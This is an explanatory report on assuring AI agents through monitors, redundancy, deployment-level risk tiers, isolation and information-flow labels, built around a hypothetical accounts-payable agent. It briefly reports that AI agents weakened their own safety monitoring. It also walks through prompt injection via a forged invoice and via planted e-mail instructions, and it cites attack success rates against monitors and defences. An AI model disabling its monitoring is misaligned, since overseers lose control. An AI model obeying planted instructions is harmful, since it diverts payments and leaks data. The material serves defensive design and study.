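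The first two are hard to satisfy together. Giving monitors different inputs can make them more independent. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) lists this as a form of diversity, along with using different models, training data and development teams. Google's Chrome browser does something like this. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model that vets each action the browser's agent proposes. It receives only a description of the action and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot give it instructions directly.

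The company could similarly have one monitor read the supplier's e-mail while another sees only the manager's request and the draft payment. An e-mail that fools the first monitor would never reach the second. But the second monitor couldn't tell whether the invoice was genuine, so it couldn't meet the requirement alone. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation in its monitor, which doesn't see tool results and so can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

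The most useful number for judging redundant checks is how often one catches what the other missed. Anthropic's study of testers has the data to calculate this for a person and a model monitor. The monitor missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those 116 (about 5%), compared with about 15% of the commands the monitor caught. Adding the testers to the monitor would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

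This also undermines the saving in tests. If two monitors each catch all 300 forged invoices, the team has learned very little about whether they would fail on the same invoice. To show by testing alone that both miss the same forgery less than once in 10,000 times, the team would again need about 30,000 forgeries. The saving therefore depends on a separate argument, based on how the team built the monitors, that they fail independently. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends using diverse components but warns against assuming that they fail independently. Even networks trained specifically to fail independently did not pass the statistical tests in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021).

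### Diversity inside a single car model

Some researchers want to build the redundancy into one large model. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, with a separate encoder for each kind of sensor. The encoders turn their inputs into a shared numerical representation, which other parts of the model use to locate objects or produce driving commands. If the camera fails, the lidar encoder should still supply enough information for the car to continue with reduced performance.

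Kirchner and colleagues compare the separate encoders to the independent halves in ASIL decomposition, and the merging of their outputs to voting. The design could well help when a sensor fails outright. It provides much weaker support for assigning lower assurance levels, because everything after the encoders depends on the same learned representation, and a fault there affects every sensor's data. The implementation they outline merges the camera and lidar data even earlier. It projects the lidar data onto the camera image and processes the result with a single network, so one calibration error could corrupt both. The proposal is a concept without experiments, and they leave verifying the independence to future work.

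BMW's voter is simple conventional code that engineers can verify to the required level, while the transformer's merging step is learned. The equivalent of that learned step in accounts payable would be a third language model that takes the outputs of two monitors and decides whether to pay. That model would need the high assurance level that the company had hoped to avoid by using two monitors.

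## The case for grading the whole deployment

A language model that can only read invoices can't pay anyone, but the same model with access to the bank tool can contribute to a $12 million theft. Supporters of the third view would therefore grade the whole deployed agent rather than the model or the guard, and would include its permissions, its setting and the people who work with it.

### Safety belongs to the system

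Aviation is the best precedent for this view, since regulators approve software only as part of a particular aircraft, engine or propeller. Rushby explains that components are hard to certify separately because engineers define their interfaces for normal operation, while certification is largely about failures. A failure can affect other components in ways that no interface describes. The requirements for Concorde's tyres, for example, covered weight, water and long, fast takeoffs, but not the possibility that a failed tyre would puncture a fuel tank. Engineers could find that hazard, which might not have existed on a different airplane, only by considering the tyres and the wing together.

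*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* applies similar reasoning to agents. Its unit of assessment is the deployment, which includes the model version, the scaffold and its settings, the tools, the credentials, the operating environment and the person accountable for it. An agent with read-only access in a test environment and the same product with live credentials are different deployments, and each needs its own evidence.

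A deployment also includes people, and a table of software levels doesn't cover them. The Profile has five autonomy tiers, T0 to T4, and at T2 a person approves every material action. To claim T2, a company needs both software that asks for approval and logs showing that reviewers take time over requests and sometimes edit or reject them. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the deployment counts as T3, where the agent works alone and asks for help when it is unsure. The company can also insert proposals that are wrong but harmless and count how many the reviewers catch. The paid testers who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands would not have supported a claim to T2.

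### Current schemes

A Profile is a claim that an agent works reliably within stated limits. For the accounts-payable agent, the claim might be that it reads invoices, updates the ledger and moves funds without prior approval (T4), only for this company's suppliers and with the guard and payment caps in place. Actions fall into twelve classes, from reading data (A1) to creating other agents (A12), and moving funds is A9.

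The evidence for the claim has three levels. At Level 1 the company compiles the claim from its own documents and settings, at Level 2 it tests the agent, and at Level 3 an independent assessor runs the tests. Autonomy, setting, actions and controls each get a level, and the lowest of the four becomes the headline level. The company or its regulator has to decide which level an agent needs.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as reversibility and data sensitivity. An agent is placed in Tier 3 if it scores a 3 on any dimension, or if it is fully autonomous and a person only watches. Tier 1 agents need documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Tier 2 agents need measures such as a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 agents need outside validation, continuous monitoring and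 reports to regulators, and may need the board's approval.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) has four tiers based on the likely consequences of failure, with duties spread over six phases from specification to monitoring. A team that fails the review at the end of a phase goes back to the previous one. The High tier is for significant but recoverable harm, includes managing financial accounts as an example, and requires extensive structured testing and documented oversight. The Critical tier is for irreversible harm and also requires a formal safety analysis, independent red teaming and a person who can intervene before the harm becomes irreversible. The accounts-payable agent matches the High tier's example, but it also fits the Critical tier's definition because a company often can't recover a payment to a thief.

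*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes a framework from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The framework lists risks from an agent's components, design and capabilities (such as making business transactions). A company rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and sets a minimum for each. Only risks that reach both minimums require specific controls. For a hypothetical research agent, this reduced 38 risks to 10, which required 17 controls in total.

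Considering likelihood as well as impact can exclude the worst failures. The research agent's minimums were 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. If the accounts-payable company used the same minimums and rated diverted payments 5 for impact but 2 for likelihood, it would drop diverted payments from the list. An aviation engineer would give the payment function level A however unlikely the failure seemed.

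### Trials on real deployments

None of these four proposals includes results from a real deployment. Liu and colleagues scored typical agents of each kind, and Khoo and colleagues worked through two hypothetical ones. Syed and colleagues say that nobody has tested their framework in production, and compiling Profiles for live agents is still a plan.

Singapore has more practical experience with simpler tiers. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the government agency IMDA, ties an agent's risk to the range of actions it can take, whether people can reverse them and how much the agent decides for itself. IMDA added more than ten case studies in May. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026), a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann, describes several of them.

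Dayos, a business software company, built an agent that handles its internal IT requests. It rates each type of request by severity, reversibility and how feasible human oversight is. The agent resets passwords by itself, and Dayos audits the resets biweekly. For requests of moderate severity, the agent proposes a fix and waits for approval. It cannot change permissions at all.

Dayos grades actions, so one agent has three degrees of freedom, depending on the action. The accounts-payable company could do the same by letting its agent pay small invoices alone, requiring a clerk's approval for large ones, and never letting it change a vendor's bank account.

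GovTech limited its first rollout of coding assistants to its own employees and low-risk systems, and allowed no external tools. During that phase, it set up central logging and monitoring, tested its guardrails against potential attacks, and learned that it had to reduce the mental load on the people approving actions. Both cases show that organisations can run an agent with graded permissions. But Rajah & Tann give no error or incident rates, so readers cannot tell how much harm the grading prevented.

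### Scoring the accounts-payable agent

Here is how two designs of the agent might score under the TrustX rubric. The first runs everything in one program. The second uses the redesigned payment tool, which pays only listed accounts, and runs the guard on a separate machine.

| Dimension | First design | Redesign | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 3 | Nobody reviews most payments |
| Decision scope | 1 | 1 | It decides one invoice at a time |
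| Temporal coupling | 2 | 2 | A note from one invoice can affect the next |
| Action authority | 3 | 3 | It executes payments |
| System reach | 3 | 3 | It connects to the bank |
| Blast radius | 3 | 2 | The redesign caps the loss from bad invoices |
| Persistence | 3 | 3 | It has long-term memory |
| Reversibility | 3 | 2 | A listed vendor can return money, and a thief won't |
| Control authority | 1 | 1 | It supervises no other agents |
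| Data sensitivity | 2 | 2 | Vendor records are confidential |
| Aggregation risk | 2 | 2 | It collects some notes about suppliers |
| Data egress paths | 2 | 2 | It has several controlled outputs |
| **Total** | **28** | **26** | |

The redesign cut the worst loss the model could cause from $12 million to $50,000 a month, but both designs are in Tier 3 because the tier depends on the highest score. Liu and colleagues also calculate an average, which they say helps separate Tier 1 from Tier 2, but it never changes the result because Tier 1 already requires a 1 on every dimension. Even without the bank tool, the agent would stay in Tier 3 because its long-term memory scores a 3.

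The score also doesn't assess individual components. If the company deleted the guard from the first design, the total would still be 28, because no dimension covers automatic checks. And it doesn't show that the vendor records need as much protection as the guard, or that the ledger formatter needs very little.

Another assessor could reasonably change a few of these numbers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective. Their score for a typical transaction agent, which executes payments, seems inconsistent with their rubric. They give it a 1 for action authority, even though the rubric assigns a 3 to "full transaction execution authority". The agent is in Tier 2, along with a tool that autocompletes code.

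### Harmless parts in a dangerous combination

The best argument for grading the whole deployment is that parts that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the company gives its agent an e-mail tool so that it can confirm to suppliers that their invoices have arrived. The agent now reads e-mail from strangers, looks up confidential vendor records and sends messages. An attacker could plant an instruction in an invoice to reply with a list of every supplier's bank account. If the agent complied, the lookup and e-mail tools would both be working as specified. A team that graded the e-mail tool by its worst malfunction, perhaps a garbled confirmation, would have given it a very low assurance level.

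Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses this kind of attack. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

The rule builds on Willison's idea of a "lethal trifecta". An attacker needs all three properties to plant an instruction and get private data out, so removing any one of them stops the attack. In Meta's example, an e-mail assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, work without access to real private data, or send messages to untrusted recipients only after a person has checked the draft. An agent that needs all three properties should run only under supervision, either with a person's approval or with another reliable check.

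The rule saves a lot of analysis. An agent with 20 tools has 1,140 combinations of three tools, and few teams would examine them all. With the rule, a developer labels each tool and input with the properties it provides and checks whether all three are present.

The accounts-payable agent has all three even without the reply tool, because it reads invoices, uses confidential records and pays money out. The redesigned payment tool restricts payments much as a list of trusted recipients would. A reply tool would add another outbound channel, which the payment guard doesn't check. The company could close that channel by allowing only a fixed confirmation message with no text from the model.

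Meta presents the rule as a supplement to other security measures. The rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, such as paying the same invoice twice. A person may also confirm a warning without reading it.

Whole-agent schemes don't automatically catch such combinations. The TrustX rubric has no dimension for reading text from strangers, so an agent that reads only internal documents could get the same score as one that reads anyone's e-mail. Khoo and colleagues mention risks from combined capabilities, but only among those that may remain after a company has applied its controls. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* gives an example in which one agent retrieves data, a second constructs a transaction and a third submits it. The Profile has to record this combined action, which none of the agents can perform alone, and assessors have to test the system as a whole.

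### Where to spend the effort

People who favour grading components can accept nearly all of this. Aviation engineers also start with the whole airplane and its functions, and only then assign levels to the parts. Adding a reply tool would change the hazards, and therefore the levels of the model and the tool, provided somebody noticed the possible leak. Meta's rule is useful as a quick check that the hazard analysis hasn't missed it.

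They object to stopping after the first step. Suppose the company has 100 days to spend on testing and review. Tier 3 requires outside validation but doesn't specify whether the validators should spend their time on the guard, the vendor records or the ledger formatter. If each component had its own level, the company would spend most of the 100 days on the guard, the credential store and the records, and would give the formatter ordinary tests.

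A single tier also gives no credit for isolation. Liu and colleagues assign a multi-agent system the highest tier of any agent in it, because one agent's problems can easily spread to the others. This is a sensible default, and car makers must do much the same unless they achieve freedom from interference by isolating the less critical parts. The TrustX rules have no equivalent exception. The company's separate machine for the guard would make the system much safer, but it would not reduce any of the company's Tier 3 duties.

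Updates are another difficulty. In the Profile's example of a bank agent that handles payment problems, the vendor releases a new model version and the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent. This is prudent because a new model can behave differently. But a company that changes models several times a year would not want to reverify its guard each time if the guard's code hasn't changed. Two open questions for the Profile are which changes need only a partial retest and how to combine evidence about components without overstating confidence in the whole.

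Rushby would combine the two approaches by certifying software components separately, under assumptions about neighbouring components, but only for a known airplane. He also requires "controlled failure", which means that the failure of one component must not cause a more serious failure in another. For the accounts-payable agent, a garbled draft from the model might delay a payment, but it must never cause the guard to approve a wrong one. Engineers can show this for a guard that compares account numbers and amounts, but it is much harder to show for a monitor that reads the same e-mail as the model.

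## Whether isolation holds when components exchange text

A forged invoice can change a monitor's verdict even when the monitor runs on its own server with its own memory and credentials, because the monitor has to read the invoice. Aircraft and car engineers developed partitioning for programs that mostly exchange numbers and commands in fixed formats, whereas the components of an agent exchange prose, much of it written by strangers.

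### What the parts of an agent share

Spatial partitioning protects a component's memory and devices, and temporal partitioning protects its access to shared resources. Here is how the two apply to the accounts-payable agent. (Tokens are the fragments of words in which providers measure text, and an endpoint is the address where a provider's model receives calls.)

| Shared resource | Partitioning | How one component could affect another | What ordinary isolation can do |
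|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Spatial | The scaffold uses the payment tool's bank key | Separate them fully, with a vault and a proxy |
| Memory store | Spatial | A note about one supplier affects another's payment | Give each supplier a separate store, though the model still reads what is in it |
| Tool descriptions | Spatial | A vendor's update changes the text that tells the model what a tool does | Freeze the descriptions, though the model still reads them |
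| Context window | Spatial | A stranger's e-mail sits beside the company's instructions | Nothing within a single model call |
| Token and rate limits | Temporal | One huge attachment uses up the day's allowance | Separate them fully, with a quota for each component |
| Model endpoint | Temporal | Heavy use by one component delays another | Give each component its own account or server |

A competent software team could handle the credentials, quotas and endpoints in a few days. The team should also deny the agent write access to its monitor, including the monitor's settings, because OpenAI's agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

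Isolation is hardest to maintain in the context window. Rushby advises giving each pair of communicating partitions its own buffer, because two senders that share one could overwrite each other's data. In a context window, the company's instructions, the vendor record and the stranger's e-mail all share one buffer as a single stream of text. The e-mail can't erase the instructions, but it can contradict them, which may have the same effect. Scaffolds mark which text came from whom, and developers train models to respect the marks. This training gives models a strong tendency to respect them, but it doesn't enforce separation as a memory management unit does.

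### A forged invoice with every boundary intact

Suppose the company splits the agent's work between two language models on separate machines. A mail reader summarises each e-mail, and a payment model drafts payments. Their only connection is a message queue with counters and checksums. To show what isolation achieves by itself, this example omits the guard and the monitor and uses the original bank tool, which accepts any account number. A fraudster sends an invoice in the name of Harlow Printing.

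1. The mail server delivers the e-mail to the mail reader, the only component that can open it.
2. The mail reader summarises it accurately. Harlow wants $48,200, has changed banks, and states that the finance department has approved the new account.
3. The queue delivers the summary once, on time and with a valid checksum.
4. The payment model reads the summary next to its instructions, takes the finance department's approval as a fact, and drafts a payment to the new account.
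5. The bank tool receives a correctly formatted request from the right component, and pays the fraudster.

No component wrote to another's memory, used another's credentials or exceeded its allotted time, and the mail reader didn't malfunction. An engineer who checked this system against the partitioning requirements would pass it.

*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, uses the term "instruction boundary collapse" for an agent's failure to separate instructions from content it should only process. Conventional programs can fail this way too, as the Clementine spacecraft did, but engineers can add a check on the commands. For a language model, any sentence might act as a command, and nobody has a check that reliably identifies the ones that will.

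Partitioning engineers worry only about faulty components and trust healthy ones to look after themselves, whereas security engineers, in Rushby's comparison, assume that any component may misbehave. The trust in healthy components fails when one of them is a language model. In Rushby's example, two programs take turns using the same scratch memory, which is safe if engineers have verified that each program works correctly whatever the other left there. A guard that compares two account numbers can meet that condition, but no evidence now available can show that a language model does, because the text in its context helps determine what it does next.

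If the payment model had level A, the mail reader would need level A too, because it can make the payment model fail. By the same reasoning, everyone with an e-mail account would need level A, which is absurd. The company also can't verify one component with simple stand-ins for the others, because tests with a stand-in mail reader that sends honest summaries would show very little about how the payment model handles the summary in step 2.

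*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that has since been fixed. An attacker could use it to expose a company's data by sending a specially written e-mail, without any employee doing anything.

### How often planted instructions succeed

Models have become much harder to fool. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested an undefended GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded in 48 of 144 banking cases (33%) and 60 of 105 Slack cases (57%). In the outside evaluation of Anthropic's newest models, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time, even without the extra checks.

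That is a large improvement, but at a 0.09% success rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would still have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. A fixed set of test attacks may also understate the danger from an attacker who adapts to the model. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that OpenAI's automated attack system consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5, though it gives no rate. A memory management unit doesn't let through 0.09% of forbidden writes, and an engineer would reject one that did.

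### Noninterference

Computer security has a precise definition of isolation that doesn't depend on where the boundaries are. To find out whether component A interferes with component B, record what B does, delete everything A did, and run the system again. B must behave exactly as before. Di Vito (1999), in *A Model of Cooperative Noninterference for Integrated Modular Avionics*, applied this to applications that share an aircraft computer:

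purge(run(c), a) = run(purge(c, a))

Here c is the list of commands from all the applications, run(c) is the record of results they produce, and purge keeps only the entries that belong to application a. The left side is what the application does when it runs with the others, and the right side is what it does when it runs alone. Di Vito had a computer check a proof that the two are equal if applications don't communicate and at most one of them can access each memory location.

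To test the accounts-payable agent, the company would delete the forged e-mail, rerun the month's invoices, and check whether payments to other suppliers changed. If any did, the e-mail interfered with them, regardless of how good the memory protection was. Because a model's output is partly random, the company would have to compare probabilities rather than single runs.

Strict noninterference, though, would stop the agent from doing its job, because a genuine invoice is supposed to cause a payment. Di Vito also found it too strong for avionics, where applications have to cooperate. Costa and colleagues reject it for agents because enforcing it to protect secrets would essentially ban any action with publicly visible effects once the agent had called a tool that might read a secret.

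Rushby describes a more useful version, which specifies the routes that information may take. In his example of an encryption unit, nothing may go directly to the network. The body of a message must pass through the encryption device, while the address goes through a separate bypass because the network has to read it. The equivalent policy for the agent would let an e-mail affect a payment only through an order number and an amount, both passed through the guard. Engineers would then have to consider only those two fields, rather than every sentence a stranger might write.

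### Integrity levels

The Biba policy, from the 1970s, deals with the quality of data. It assigns an integrity level to each component and piece of data. A component may read only from its own level or above, and write only to its own level or below, so nothing of high integrity depends on something of low integrity.

An integrity level describes where data came from, while an assurance level describes how much evidence there is about a component. A mail server built to assurance level A would still deliver low-integrity e-mail.

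Under the Biba integrity model, the bank tool has high integrity and the e-mail has low integrity. A language model that reads the e-mail must also be rated low, so it can't send anything to the bank tool. This would be very secure, but the company would have to pay its suppliers by hand because the agent couldn't act on invoices it received by e-mail.

In 1987, Clark and Wilson proposed an alternative modelled on commercial practice. In Rushby's summary, users may change important data only through "well-formed transactions", and duties are separated so that whoever authorises a purchase doesn't also select the vendor. The company's redesigned payment tool, which looks up the supplier's account itself, allows only well-formed transactions. The forged Harlow invoice could then at worst cause a payment to the real Harlow, and only if an open order matched it.

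### Labels that reduce an agent's permissions

Clark and Wilson's approach requires somebody to design a safe transaction for each task. Labels are more general. In FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, the model begins with full permissions and loses some of them if it reads untrusted text. For an invoice, it would work as follows:

1. The scaffold labels the company's instructions as trusted and the supplier's e-mail as untrusted. Anything derived from both is untrusted.
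2. The scaffold stores the e-mail in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass that name to a tool without seeing the contents. It can also have a second model, which has no tools, answer a question about the e-mail, and the scaffold stores the answer in another variable.
4. If the model needs to read the e-mail itself, it can open the variable. Its whole context then becomes untrusted.
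5. Before each consequential action, conventional code checks the labels and refuses any action that the model chose in an untrusted context.

FIDES chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, whereas CaMeL's planner writes the whole plan in advance. FIDES can look at untrusted data, but it must then give up some actions.

The damage the model could do therefore depends on what it has read. Once it has opened a stranger's e-mail, it can no longer contribute to a diverted payment, so its later actions don't need level A evidence. The code that attaches and checks the labels needs that evidence instead.

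Labels can also stop accidental leaks. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an assistant that answers Alex's e-mail. Priya has sent Alex unpublished sales figures, and Marco has asked about them. A reply based on both messages may go only to people allowed to read both. Alex is the only such person, so the assistant can't send the reply to Marco without asking.

The technique is still new. In May, Microsoft (2026) added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. GitHub's command-line coding agent also has experimental support, but only for selected tools.

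### What labels cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent based on GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked it:

| Tasks | No defence | Ordinary agent with labels | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With the labels enforced, no attack achieved anything the policies forbade. An ordinary agent fails so many tasks because the first untrusted message taints its whole conversation. FIDES avoids much of this by hiding messages in variables, but GPT-4o often confused the variables, which is largely why it did badly on the travel tasks. With OpenAI's o1, a better model, FIDES completed 68% of them, so part of the loss in completed tasks should shrink as models improve.

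The policy itself causes the rest of the loss. Costa and colleagues classify a task as data-dependent if the agent can't choose its actions without seeing what its tools return. These tasks make up 5% of the office tasks, 10% of travel, 43% of Slack and 44% of banking. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it, which the labels are meant to prevent.

Later results are better, with one exception that matters for paying invoices. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, built an agent in a small programming language in which every value carries a label. They compared it with CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks:

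| System | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| LLMbda agent | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| LLMbda agent | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 0 of 432 |
| LLMbda agent, no release of data | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% | 0 of 432 |

The researchers ran only 16 tasks, three times each, so a difference of ten points means little. The drop with CaMeL's policies on is more convincing because it also appeared with a second model, and because Nikolaou and colleagues found that the policies blocked half of the same banking tasks. The attack figures somewhat overstate the labels' effect. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the agent's plan would never include, so separating the planner from the data was generally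 enough to stop the attack.

The LLMbda agent completes more tasks because its planner can mark certain untrusted data as acceptable for a particular use. The planner does this while writing the plan, before it has seen any outside data, so an attacker can't use that data to influence what it marks as acceptable. But this means a language model decides which boundaries to relax, and that decision would need a high assurance level.

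Both successful attacks were on the same task. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false request. Garby and colleagues consider this a limit of the whole approach. The user did ask the agent to follow the file, and labels can't show whether its contents are genuine, although the labels would have blocked the payment if not for the release. CaMeL's original evaluation included a successful attack of the same kind.

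The accounts-payable agent's only task is to process invoices. Labels can prevent an invoice from making the agent do anything else, but they don't detect false invoices, so the company still has to compare invoices with its orders and deliveries.

### Where labels go wrong

Labels protect data only where the system tracks it. Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserts an untrusted value into longer text, CaMeL treats the result as trusted, so an account number from an e-mail could lose its label. They also found that CaMeL's retry loop runs outside the tracking, so a program that repeatedly fails and retries can leak a secret one bit at a time.

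The remedy is a computer-checked proof that covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during the run. Roughly, it shows that untrusted inputs cannot change the probabilities of trusted results, except through an explicit release or by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof applies to the interpreter that actually calls the model. It is the kind of evidence a level A component needs and the best available for any of these systems.

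Someone has to attach the right label to each source. FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so a malicious description from a tool's vendor would start with a trusted label. Microsoft and GitHub label files from private code repositories as trusted and those from public ones as untrusted. That is a sensible default, but an employee can paste a stranger's text into a private file, and the text would then be labeled as trusted.

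Labels also accumulate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns of "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and tracking them becomes pointless. An agent with long-term memory is especially prone to this. If it saves a note about Harlow after reading Harlow's e-mail, the note is untrusted, and so is the context of any later session in which the agent reads it. The same paper suggests that signed documents from known senders could justify narrower labels. A signed invoice would at least prove which supplier's systems it came from.

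Dropping the label from the note would be worse. Cai and Wen (2026) argue in *Ghost in the Agent* that untrusted text can influence an agent through a paraphrase, a decision or a memory from an earlier session, even if none of the original words survive. Their system, NeuroTaint, detected many more of these influences than FIDES did across 400 test scenarios. But it works offline, so it could help the company understand a theft but wouldn't stop the payment.

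### How narrow a channel has to be

Restricting the form of what passes between components can also restore isolation. If the mail reader can return only an order number and an amount, a stranger's prose never reaches the payment model. FIDES labels can record whether a value is free text, a choice from a list, or a yes or no. A company might then let an untrusted yes or no affect an important action, on the grounds that one bit cannot hold an instruction.

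The harm a one-bit answer can do depends on the question. "Does this e-mail contain an invoice?" is fairly safe, because a wrong answer wastes a few minutes. "Has the finance department approved the new account?" is also a yes-or-no question, but a wrong answer could cost $12 million. The company should get that answer from its own records rather than from the e-mail, no matter how narrow the channel is.

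Many small answers can also pass a lot of information to the planner. An eight-digit account number contains about 27 bits, so 27 yes-or-no questions about an e-mail could reveal the whole number. Foerster and colleagues faced this problem when adapting FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. They let the planner ask yes-or-no questions about the screen, which it couldn't see. Enough questions would have revealed everything on the screen, so they had to cap the number of steps.

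A narrow channel can also make decisions worse. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if there has been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions because outsiders can write them. In some runs the model flagged a large transaction as suspicious based on the amount alone and changed the password. AgentDojo counted this as a success, but a person would have wanted to know first what the payment was for.

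Structured channels suit tasks in which someone can list the possible answers in advance, such as extracting an amount or sorting e-mail into five categories. They also allow an agent to summarise a document and forward the summary without acting on it. They rule out tasks in which a stranger's text has to determine what happens next, such as following an unfamiliar installation guide or negotiating a late delivery with a supplier who keeps proposing new terms. Some companies want agents mainly for such tasks.

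### Releasing data by hand

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES so that the agent knows the labels and policies and can ask its user to make an exception by vouching for a piece of untrusted data. Suppose an e-mail lists ten jobs. An agent that asked for approval of each action would interrupt its user ten times. If the user instead reads the e-mail and vouches for it, the agent can do all ten after one interruption.

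On AgentDojo, this reduced the number of interruptions by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES, and the agent completed up to 9% more tasks without human help. Kolluri and colleagues also object to the usual way of measuring how much labels hinder an agent. Researchers compare a labelled agent that gets no help with an undefended agent that may do anything, whereas real products require user approval for consequential actions. They argue that it would be fairer to compare how often each agent has to ask. Their objection is a good one for a coding assistant with a user at the keyboard, but weaker for the accounts-payable agent, which usually has nobody to ask.

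Their experiments included no attacks and assumed that people would approve every request that led to a completed task, so the results show how often the agent asks for approval, but not how often a person would release a forged e-mail. The paid testers in Anthropic's study let most of the dangerous commands through, which suggests that people might release forged e-mails too. Releasing an e-mail may be harder to judge than approving a command, because the clerk vouches for everything in it, including text that may not be visible on the page.

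Releasing e-mails also saves the company little work, because most of them lead to a single payment, so two thousand releases a month would take as long as two thousand approvals. A clerk could more usefully release a single fact, such as a supplier's new bank account. The clerk can telephone the supplier at the number already on file, confirm the account and enter it in the vendor records. The agent then uses the account from the records, and the e-mail serves only to prompt the call.

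The monitor can't avoid the e-mail in this way, because its job is to judge the whole text. Under an integrity policy, its verdict is therefore untrusted. A forged invoice that leads the monitor to hold a payment takes a few minutes of a clerk's time, but one that leads it to approve a payment may lose the company the money. The company can let the monitor stop payments that the guard would allow, but never let it approve payments that the guard would refuse. A fraudster who fools the monitor then removes one check but gains no new power. For invoices that no guard can judge, however, the only other check may be the model that drafted the payment, which has read the same e-mail.

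## Whether model components fail independently

A second monitor is useful only if it catches forged invoices that the first one misses. Software engineers ran into the problem of components failing in the same cases decades before language models, when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several people each write their own version.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification. The system runs every version on the same input and uses the majority output. The expected reliability depends on the versions failing independently. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used a pair of programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used pairs for signals. One proposal was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists, on the grounds that voting would make elaborate development unnecessary.

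Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported the first large test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more, comparing 241 outputs per test with those of a carefully checked reference program. The tests simulated unusual radar events, and Knight and Leveson estimated that a million of these would take about twenty years to occur in real operation.

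Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Programs from both universities shared the mistakes, so copying is unlikely. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half the faults in the experiment involved two or more programs.

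Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The experiment did have limits, since it covered only one programming problem, the programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the students had little work experience. Knight and Leveson claimed only that several versions together may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts.

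Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them. Agents from several suppliers made this mistake, in all three languages.

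Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed 387 times, and the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131 times. But much of that improvement came from outvoting a single program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used a far larger set of 224 programming problems and had twelve models write solutions. Voting among five solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain. The accounts-payable company could therefore expect some benefit from having two models each write a version of its guard,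 but a proof about one version would be worth more.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

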